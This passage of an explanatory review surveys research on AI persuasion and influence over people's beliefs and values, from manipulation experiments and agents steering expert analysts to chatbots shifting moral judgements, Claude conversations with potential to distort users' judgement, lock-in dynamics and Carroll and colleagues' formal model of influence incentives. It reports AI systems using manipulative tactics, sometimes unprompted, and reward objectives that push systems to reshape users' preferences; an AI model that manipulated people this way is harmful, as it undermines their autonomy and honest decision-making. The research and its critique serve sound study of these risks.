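The version of the model told to manipulate used manipulative techniques more than three times as often as the other version, but it did not change significantly more minds about policy. Both versions did better than the cards on opinions and petitions. Both also did better than the cards on investments, where the instructions to manipulate helped on only one measure, strengthening the opinion of people who already leaned the model's way. For supplements, the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards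 did, and the version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the participant agreeing with the model, while those that disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, but a model might also use guilt mainly when someone is already resisting.

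Developers therefore can't tell how much influence a model has by counting its manipulative phrases, or how it changed people's opinions by measuring only the changes. Results from one place or subject also don't reliably predict results in others. Participants in India differed from those in the UK and US on nearly every measure, and were more willing to commit themselves on policy and health even though their existing opinions strengthened less.

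### Conspiracy theories

AI's ability to change minds by presenting a lot of evidence can also correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which a chatbot argued with people who believed conspiracy theories and reduced their belief. The researchers checked on participants again two months later, a long follow-up for this kind of research at the time.

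Later work supports the idea that evidence makes such conversations effective. A 2025 study involving the same three researchers found that chatbots persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts, according to Akbulut and colleagues. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

If people can't tell true claims from false ones, the same large amount of information can inform some people and mislead others. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the accuracy of AI persuasion will then depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the systems. They also found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Whether a persuasive chatbot leaves people better informed depends partly on what they would have heard otherwise, since much ordinary political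 campaigning is also misleading.

### Steering choices without telling people

People who ask a chatbot for advice may assume that it is neutral, while someone who argues with it about immigration can see which side it is on. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) raises the concern that companies could use their AI assistants to shape people's decisions for profit. Its experiment had people make financial or emotional decisions. The paper argues for testing real people because simulated users lack beliefs, emotions and a sense of risk that change during a conversation and affect how easily someone can be influenced.

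#### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested the effect of such a commercial motive. Regular readers browsed a real catalogue of e-books and chose one to receive after the experiment. One group used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, a second talked with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and a third talked with a chatbot that actively promoted them. The researchers recorded whether people chose a sponsored book, whether they noticed any attempt to persuade them, and whether they would rather keep the book or take a dollar.

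Persuasion changed which books people chose. But people who had been steered were not significantly more likely to take the dollar, so they seemed to value their choice about as much as anyone else did. A dollar is a rough test that may miss small disappointments, and a difference that isn't significant could still exist. Even so, the result suggests that asking customers whether they are satisfied may not reveal steering.

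#### Professional judgement

Readers may not care much which of two books they get, but experts might be expected to hold more firmly to decisions in their own field. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who delegate work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that article, with 50 professional analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data.

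Each analyst used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work out whether a fictional advice programme had made farms more productive and whether to expand it. The analysts had to make four decisions about the analysis, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to include. Each decision had two defensible answers, and a coin toss determined which one the agent would favour. The agent had to make the best honest case for that answer, without distorting the data. The analysts didn't know about the coin toss.

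The analysts chose the answer the agent favoured 86 percent of the time. A coin toss decided which answer the agent favoured, so the figure would have been about 50 percent if the agent had no influence. If analysts follow the agent equally often whichever answer it favours, then 86 percent choose an answer when the agent favours it and 14 percent choose it when the agent favours the other. The agent's preference therefore changes the share of analysts who choose an answer by 72 percentage points.

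Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent favoured the other answer, compared with 6 percent when it agreed with them, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the study.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a weaker effect. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54 percent of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36 percent when it didn't, but with so few analysts this difference could be due to chance. By then the analysts had results and a threshold for success to compare them with, but those results depended on the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of recommendations to expand or end the programme from the agent's earlier preferences alone, while always guessing the more common recommendation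 would have been right 61 percent of the time. Most of the agent's influence may have come through technical choices that few people would think of as persuasion.

The analysts mostly remembered what they had decided, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent when they justified their choices, while 77 percent repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Just over half said the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. The agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced the other analysts, according to *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report from Obozrevatel.

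It is unclear how many of the analysts were persuaded. If both answers are defensible, accepting the agent's suggestion is a reasonable way to save time, and an analyst who does so may not have changed their mind. Repeating the agent's arguments doesn't prove that an analyst was misled either, since the arguments were honest. The researchers made the agent's preferences stronger than normal to measure their effect, so 86 percent is not an estimate of how often analysts follow an agent at work.

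The study also can't show whether analysts are better off without an agent. Another 11 people chose to work without one. They took longer and made more serious mistakes, but Mediafax notes that they also had less experience.

The consequences are greater for a profession than for any one analyst, because if many research teams use agents with the same preferences, their conclusions can agree without being independent. The problem also affects AI safety, where people use AI systems to run and interpret experiments on other AI systems and rely on human experts to check the work.

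### From paid conversations to lasting goals

Participants in most of these experiments were paid to spend several minutes on a subject that someone else had chosen. Few people would read a 300-word message about farm subsidies from a political campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages tend to differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. But hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week, including about politics, so an assistant doesn't need to find an audience the way a campaign does.

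The participants also had no history with the AI they talked to. People may be more suspicious of a familiar assistant once it has misled them, or trust it more after months of good advice. A single conversation of 10 or 15 minutes can't test either possibility.

These experiments are also limited because the researchers gave the AI systems their goals. The results show what the systems can do when someone uses them to influence people, which a campaign or an advertiser could do as easily as a researcher, but not how often an ordinary assistant would try to influence people without being told to. The closest evidence is that 8.8 percent of Gemini's replies contained manipulative tactics when it hadn't been instructed to use them, though it had still been told to promote something. A system could develop the goal of influencing people on its own only if its training rewarded that behavior,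 as in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

The experiments measured opinions or single choices, such as making a donation or picking a book, not lasting changes in what people want. Much of the political persuasion seems to have worked through claims about the world, which can change what people prefer without changing their values, as with Alice and the salt in her soup. Ratings of a policy from 0 to 100 can't show whether people's values changed, so researchers would have to measure what people value separately from what they believe.

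## What experiments show about changes in values

A value is a lasting standard, so researchers can't detect a change in one by comparing a single answer before and after a conversation. Some experiments ask people to judge a particular act, for example by rating from 1 to 9 how immoral it is for a manager to promote a relative who does her job badly. Others ask people how much various things matter to them in general.

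One of the most established questionnaires for general values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory arranges 19 values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The values form four groups: openness to change (such as independence), self-enhancement (such as achievement), conservation (such as security and tradition) and self-transcendence (such as care for others). The first two concern a person's own interests, and the last two concern relations with other people. Each of the questionnaire's 57 items briefly describes someone, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them.

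Researchers then subtract each respondent's average rating, because some people give high ratings to everything. If Alice gives achievement a 5 and tradition a 3, and her average is 4, her scores are +1 and −1. Someone who gives them a 6 and a 4, with an average of 5, has the same priorities. Because the scores are relative, a higher rating for one value lowers the scores of the others, even if the person cares about them as much as before.

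People's answers can change while their values stay the same. Someone may judge the manager less harshly after thinking of an excuse for him, without approving of favouritism any more than before. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, also distinguish a person's overall ranking of values, which changes slowly over years, from the priorities that are active during a particular decision. Those priorities depend on context and can change when people are simply asked to reflect on their values. Answers can also change because of regression to the mean, in which people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one next time, whatever happens in between.

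### Moral judgements two weeks after a conversation

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight acts, such as a judge taking a friend's case or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. Participants rated each act, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again.

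For four of the acts, the chatbot secretly tried to change the participant's rating by discussing the act. If the participant had rated it above 5, the chatbot pushed for leniency, for example by asking about the pressure the person was under. If the rating was below 5, it pushed for a stricter judgement, for example by bringing up the harm that might follow. For the other four acts, the control, it chatted about a neutral topic such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated the same eight acts again.

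| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Cohen's d measures a change relative to how much scores vary, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Cohen's d was 1.58 just after the push for strictness and 0.83 just after the push for leniency. Two weeks later, it was 2.27 for strictness in the main text (2.07 in the abstract) and 1.05 for leniency. These values probably look so large partly because ratings that all start on one side of 5 can't vary much. On the nine-point scale, the immediate changes were about one and a quarter points for strictness and half a point for leniency.

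The abstract describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant in either direction. Regression to the mean is a bigger concern, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where they would tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Neither group moved significantly during the neutral chat, so the immediate effect seems real. Over the next two weeks, the control ratings that began above 5 fell, while those the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings also narrowed, so some of the remaining leniency would probably have appeared without persuasion.

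Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and those ratings changed much less consistently. They shifted overall just after the conversations, but that shift was gone two weeks later, although by then people whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness did want more punishment. If participants had come to care more or less about fairness, we might expect their views on punishment to change as well. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot had targeted only immorality and that punishment is a separate kind of judgement. That may be right, but then the result looks more like a change in how people judged particular acts than a change in their values.

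Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer that people didn't notice the persuasion, but this evidence is indirect, since someone can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like whoever is making it. The researchers also suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days. But this experiment had no human persuader for comparison, and discussing an act for five minutes differs from learning what a group thinks of it.

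### A temporary shift towards personal concerns

Rahman and colleagues studied conversations in which the AI was not supposed to persuade anyone. They asked 200 adults in the US to write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, someone had to choose between a better job in another city and staying in the city they and their partner preferred. After each dilemma, participants answered a different set of 19 items from Schwartz's questionnaire.

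Before giving advice on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend a decision or promote any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

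Compared with the readers, people shifted towards personal concerns by 0.43 points after talking with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. The effects were modest, with standardised sizes of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. Self-enhancement accounted for most of the shift. The relative score for self-transcendence fell, but people's raw ratings of it barely changed, so they were not reporting much less concern for others.

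By the third dilemma, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. The people who had talked with a model moved back towards where they began, but about a third of the narrowing came from the control group, which kept drifting towards personal concerns.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that all three models pushed people the same way because commercial models tend to express values typical of Western societies, which put more weight on autonomy and achievement. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Participants in the conversation groups spent almost four minutes longer on the second dilemma and had to type their own thoughts, so the extra reflection could have caused some of the shift. Even a brief shift can matter if someone decides whether to take the job before the shift fades.

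### Why one change lasted longer

The difference may arise because Teng's chatbot was meant to change people's judgements. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which people analysed, defended or questioned particular values. The exercises produced small to medium changes in reported priorities, and the effects of one 30-minute exercise were still detectable four weeks later. The effects of deliberate influence may therefore last for weeks, even when measured with a general questionnaire.

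The follow-up questions also differed. Teng's participants rated the same acts again, so anyone who had decided that hitting a student's hand wasn't so bad could remember that conclusion. Rahman's participants faced a new dilemma and new questionnaire items, only minutes later. This tested whether the influence carried over to another decision, which is closer to a change in values. Regression to the mean could also have made Teng's effect look more durable than it was.

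One experiment could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning people to a persuasive or neutral chatbot, then testing them two weeks later on old cases, new cases and general values. Existing results show that a short conversation can change moral verdicts and the priorities people report while making a decision, but they don't yet show a lasting change in what people value.

### Moral judgement in ordinary conversations

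In the laboratory, researchers choose the moral questions. To find out what happens when users choose their own, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three problems, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

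- Reality distortion would occur if the assistant led the person to believe that a forest with endangered species was degraded scrubland.
- Value judgement distortion would occur if the person knew the facts but the conversation pressured them into believing that economic needs should come first.
- Action distortion would occur if the person still valued the forest but had the assistant write a public comment that failed to express their view.

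The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for each distortion. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Severe potential for each of the other two distortions was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1 percent of those about software.

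Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations on a scale with only four levels, from none to severe. Over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that would include any cases the human rated severe and the model rated moderate. The rates are therefore rough, as the researchers acknowledge.

Value judgement distortion is the category most relevant to changes in values. In conversations with moderate or severe potential for this distortion, users nearly always asked for a moral verdict, often about someone in their lives, and rarely objected to Claude's answer. In some of these conversations, Claude called the user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said the user should leave.

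#### Distortion and moral learning

People can also learn about morality from a conversation. Sharma and colleagues consider a judgement distorted if it is not authentic to the person's own values, which they believe people must discover for themselves. They do not count changing one's mind or deferring to advice as a distortion in itself.

Authenticity isn't visible in a transcript, so how a conversation is classified depends on who judges it. A conversation counts as free of potential distortion if the assistant helps the user clarify their values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. The potential is moderate if the user regularly lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, and severe if the user systematically hands their moral judgement over to it.

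This spares researchers from having to decide which values are correct. But someone who repeatedly asked for Claude's opinion, thought hard about its arguments and came to agree could look like someone who had stopped thinking. The rule could also miss influence. Rahman's thinking partners offered considerations and left the decision to the user, so they would probably have passed, even though talking with them shifted people's priorities.

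Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018 percent. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of distortion of value judgements, but their method relied on users recognising the problem within the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed might see nothing to regret.

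#### How users rated these conversations

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when there were signs of distorted value judgements or actions, probably because those signs often included regret.

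This suggests that training directly on users' ratings could reward some of these conversations, though the study couldn't compare each answer with another that the same user might have received. The researchers also tested a reward model on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. On these prompts, choosing the answer it scored highest from up to 32 candidates didn't substantially change the rate of disempowering answers.

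Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The study also has no control group, so it can't show what these users would have valued without Claude.

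### Experiments with social media feeds

Field experiments on feeds have control groups and follow people through weeks of ordinary use. In a large study published in 2023, which academics conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with posts in chronological order. This substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

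Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, point out that turning an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they randomly assigned 4,965 users in the US to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Because only some participants had already been using the algorithmic feed, the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning it on and turning it off.

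Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalties and their hostility towards the other party did not change detectably. Turning the algorithm off for people who had been using it had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

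The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began following more accounts run by conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. But participants had originally chosen their own feeds, so those who had avoided the algorithm may also have differed in how they would react to it. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but couldn't rule out differences in personality.

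Of all these measures, the ranking of policy issues comes closest to showing what people care about, but someone may rank crime higher only because a feed has led them to believe it is rising. The experiment also doesn't confirm Russell's theory that feeds make people more extreme to make their clicks easier to predict. The algorithm favoured posts with many likes and comments, but the researchers didn't test whether changing people's politics improved its performance.

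A feed can affect polarisation when someone selects its content for that purpose. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* describes a ten-day experiment from 2025 in which researchers reordered the X feeds of just over 1,200 people to show more or less political hostility. This produced a shift in polarisation that would previously have taken at least three years.

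These results complicate the no-action baseline, because switching off a feed that someone has used for years doesn't show what their values would have been if they had never used it.

### Feedback between models and their users

A chatbot can also influence a whole population if developers train it on what its users say. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to other people, and then learn them again from those people with more confidence. The result could be lock-in, where one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and the alternatives disappear. (Reward lock-in is something else: keeping one person at the preferences a system learned from them.)

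Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same number. In each round, every user makes a noisy measurement and tells the AI their current estimate. The AI combines these estimates and reports the result to everyone. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it includes their own estimates, so they count the same evidence twice.

Suppose the first measurements happen to be a little too high. The AI repeats the error, users become more confident in it, and the AI then learns from their increased confidence. Eventually new measurements have too little weight to correct it. If λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI, the group is certain not to settle on the true answer when

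(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

A trust value of 1 means giving someone else's estimate the same weight as one's own. With 100 users and both trust values at 0.05, the left side is 0.25 and the group eventually finds the truth. With both at 0.2, it is 4 and the group locks in an error. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust an opinion less when it comes from a larger group, which would make the threshold for lock-in harder to cross. Fact-checking and sources of information that don't depend on users could also prevent lock-in.

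The theorem concerns questions with a true answer, so it applies more directly to beliefs than to values. For values, the researchers look for a loss of diversity. They simulated 100 people with a small language model, gave them conflicting opinions on topics such as population decline, and had them repeatedly consult an AI authority that summarised what they all thought. In one run, opinions began in two camps and were almost identical after 200 rounds. The simulation illustrates the mechanism, but real people may not trust an authority as readily as simulated people instructed to trust it.

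They also analysed WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The diversity of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions were released and stayed lower, although it increased in some other cases. The drops fit the hypothesis, but they could also have occurred because a new version attracted different users or changed what people used it for. Messages to a chatbot are also an indirect measure of values.

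Measures of diversity could also miss a change that affects everyone. Rahman and colleagues found that their participants' values shifted in a common direction, but their rankings of those values did not become more similar. If millions of people came to value achievement slightly more, they could still disagree with each other as much as before.

### The missing long-term trials

Neither Teng nor Rahman followed people who used an assistant every day for months, and both call for longer studies. Teng and colleagues cite two longer randomised trials of chatbots from 2025. Fang and colleagues studied the psychosocial effects of extended chatbot use, and Heinz and colleagues tested a chatbot for mental health treatment. Neither trial was designed to measure what people value.

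A trial of whether AI assistants change people's values would have to measure those values several times, including after people stopped using the assistant, and check whether any change affected their behaviour and their judgement of new cases. A control group would be hard to find, because many people already use assistants and might refuse to give them up for months. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, which would show how much its design matters but not how people would have changed without one. The experiment on X suggests recruiting new users as well as experienced ones, since daily users may have changed before the trial begins.

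## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Even a perfect long-term trial could show how an assistant changed people's values but not which values it should have served. If Alice asks for help with her diet in January and for a burger in June, both wishes are hers, but her assistant can't satisfy both. Philosophers studied a closely related problem, how to make choices for one's later self, long before AI assistants existed.

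### Choosing for a later self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that when he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later lost the desire. Now he is older and no longer wants to write poems. Few people would think his old ambition gives him a reason to write them. Yet many would say he should save money for things he will want only in old age, because it shouldn't matter when a desire occurs. If timing doesn't matter, then past desires should count too. An assistant that gave equal weight to all of Alice's desires, whenever she had them, would have to include those she gave up years ago.

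L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices such as whether to have a child. People usually decide by imagining how each option would turn out and how much they would like it. But someone who has never been a parent can't know what being a parent is like, and becoming one may change what they care about. Even if a reliable friend told them they would end up delighted, they still wouldn't know whether to judge the choice by their present preferences or by the ones they would acquire. Paul concludes that the usual way of choosing rationally fails in such cases.

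Richard Pettigrew disagrees in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, gives each a weight, and recommends the option with the highest weighted average of their ratings. Suppose that in January Alice rates keeping to her diet at 10 and abandoning it at 0, while in June she rates them at 2 and 8. With equal weights, keeping to the diet wins 6 to 4. If her June self gets three quarters of the weight, abandoning it wins 6 to 4.

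Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's proposal is a significant step forward, but they doubt anyone knows how to set the weights. If Alice reconsiders the weights at every decision, she may weigh her selves equally in January and commit to the diet, then favour her present self in June and drop it. The weights may also be hard to separate from the ratings, since Alice's low rating in January may already reflect how little she wants to become someone who lives on burgers.

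Parfit, Paul and Pettigrew were mostly concerned with people choosing for themselves. An assistant that chooses for Alice can also affect the preferences she will later use to judge the choice. If it gives weight to those future preferences, it has a reason to influence what they will be.

### A model of a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues describe this situation with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It consists of five parts:

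M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S and A are the world states and actions of an ordinary Markov decision process. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next cognitive state as well as the next world state, so an action can change the person too. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′).

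The person can therefore evaluate the same event differently in different cognitive states, including events that happen while they are in another one. A sober person can have an opinion about what a friend should do when they are drunk. A policy π is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises

E_π[Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})],

where the sum runs over the H steps from t = 0 to t = H − 1 and a single cognitive state scores them all. If some policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach, it is a natural choice. If no such policy exists, the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous, and the system needs some further rule for deciding whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues write such a rule as a utility function U(ξ), where ξ is the whole history of actions, world states and cognitive states.

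Once U is chosen, the person's cognitive state, θ, can be treated as part of the state of the world, and the researchers prove that any DR-MDP then reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. An engineer might therefore object that the extra machinery is unnecessary, but the reduction doesn't help anyone choose U. An engineer who puts θ into the state and scores each step by the person's current reactions has already chosen a U, perhaps without noticing.

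The model also defines influence and influence incentives exactly. Let P_π be the probability distribution over the person's sequence of cognitive states when the system follows policy π, and let P₀ be the distribution when the system does nothing (the no-action baseline). A policy influences the person if P_π ≠ P₀. An objective creates an influence incentive if P_π* ≠ P₀ for every optimal policy π*.

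This definition is broader than the instrumental control incentive of Everitt and colleagues, because it includes side effects that earn the system nothing.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown conspiracies at −100 and doing nothing at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being shown them at 100 and doing nothing at −100. (The scores for doing nothing come from a second example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.)

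Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracies, even if he should come to believe in them. The other Bob wants it always to show them, even if he should stop believing. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous. Over three steps, starting with natural Bob, the totals are:

| Who scores the steps | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step (real-time reward) | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
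| Bob as he is at the end (final reward) | 30 | 300 |
| Bob as he was at the start (initial reward) | 30 | −300 |

Maximizing real-time reward means turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. With two steps, doing nothing is still better, scoring 20 against 0. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this objective, because their reward is usually engagement, which reflects what the user is like at the time.

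An AI that maximizes final reward would influence Bob even if there is only one step, because Bob gives this 100 points after being influenced. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this objective if each word or word fragment of an answer counts as a step, since people judge the answer after reading it. If the whole answer counts as one step, the training is closer to an objective that covers only the next step. Carroll and colleagues warn that all such comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions.

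Initial reward leaves natural Bob alone, which makes it seem safe, but it can lock in the preferences he started with. Using initial reward resembles a common plan for alignment, in which developers learn what someone wants and then train a system to pursue it. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would show him conspiracies forever, and if he recovered by chance, it would influence him back. Learning his preferences again later might not end this reward lock-in, because if he were still a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more of the same.

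Lock-in can also happen in more ordinary cases. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

#### The same numbers in another story

The preferences a person has before an AI influences them are not always the obvious ones to count, even if natural Bob may seem the right judge in his case. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can do nothing, or it can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but energetic Diana does, even for times when she is tired. The payoffs and transitions are exactly the same as Bob's, yet many people would say that energetic Diana is the better judge.

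If natural Bob should prevail in one case and energetic Diana in the other, no formula that depends only on the mathematical structure can give the right answer in both. The model leaves out what distinguishes the cases, such as whether misinformation caused the change, so designers would have to identify every morally relevant difference and add it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this is practical for something like a social media feed, which could influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

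#### Whether the scores are comparable

Defenders of real-time reward could say that the example's scores are contrived. If becoming a conspiracy theorist were so bad for Bob over a long period, natural Bob should have scored it far below −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the other Bob could then raise his own scores, and so on without end. Both would be voting strategically, and the model has no rule for where they should stop.

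In another example, a person in their original state gives the system 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing them. Once influenced, they give it 25 points for doing nothing and 20 for influencing them. In both states, the person prefers the system to do nothing, by 5 points. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 points in real-time reward. Influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at the last one earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, so a system that maximizes real-time reward does that.

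The system acts against the wishes of both selves because the influenced self gives everything higher scores. Someone could defend this if higher scores mean that the person is better off. But if the influenced self merely scores more generously, the system has changed the person without benefiting them. Real-time reward assumes that the two selves' scores are comparable, and philosophers and economists have long disputed whether such comparisons make sense.

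### The poet who hates poetry

The argument for initial reward is that a system which ignores a person's later preferences has no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a poet to show that this is wrong. In their version, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, and he would hate being one.

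An assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences will push him to become a poet and keep encouraging him to write. He will come to hate poetry, which isn't the assistant's goal but is an unavoidable result of giving him what he wanted. Once he is a poet, he rates his life at −10 per step, but the assistant continues because the original Derek would have approved. It would do the same however low that rating was.

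Serving someone's original preferences therefore isn't the same as preserving them. To preserve Derek's ambition, an assistant would have to leave it unfulfilled. Derek's case is also closer to ordinary life than Bob's, since people often achieve what they wanted and then no longer want it.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose evaluation counts. In the table, R_θ(t) is short for R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). For every objective but the last, the system maximises the expected value of the formula.

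| Objective | Formula or condition | Motivation | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ_t R_{θ_t}(t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Influences Bob if the horizon is longer than two steps |
| Final reward | Σ_t R_{θ_H}(t) | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier self, so the system can create its own judge |
| Initial reward | Σ_t R_{θ_0}(t) | Ignoring later preferences should remove the reason to change them | Locks in the starting preferences, or pushes Derek into poetry |
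| Natural shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P₀(θ_t = θ) R_θ(t) | People change without the system, and those changes should count | Doesn't aim to improve on the baseline, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ_t R_{θ_t}(t), using only policies with P_π = P₀ | Without influence, serving the current self seems safe | Forbids good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
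| Myopic reward | R_{θ_t}(t), one step at a time | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Can still influence people within one step, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ_t R_{θ*}(t) | One cognitive state, θ*, is the correct judge | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | A Pareto-efficient policy among those that no reachable self rates below inaction | Every self should do at least as well as without the system | Often permits only inaction |

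The natural shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system. Carroll and colleagues' earlier penalties on preference shift used a similar idea. The reward lets people grow, which avoids one kind of lock-in, but it doesn't help Derek. He would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so the preferences used for scoring still favor his becoming a poet.

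Privileged reward includes proposals to serve what people would want if they were better informed or thought more clearly, such as coherent extrapolated volition. This approach could work well with the right θ*, but the formula doesn't provide a way to find it, and people may never reach the ideal state from which they could say what they want.

Constrained real-time reward is the only objective that by definition rules out influence, so a system following it would not influence Bob or Derek. The objective would also prevent a tutor from giving a pupil an interest in mathematics that the pupil would not otherwise have developed.

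### Giving every self a veto

The last objective, ParetoUD, is the researchers' own attempt to allow good influence without having to define it. Its first condition is unambiguous desirability, the "UD" in the name. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score that cognitive state θ gives to policy π. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Inaction always meets this condition, so the second condition requires Pareto efficiency. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

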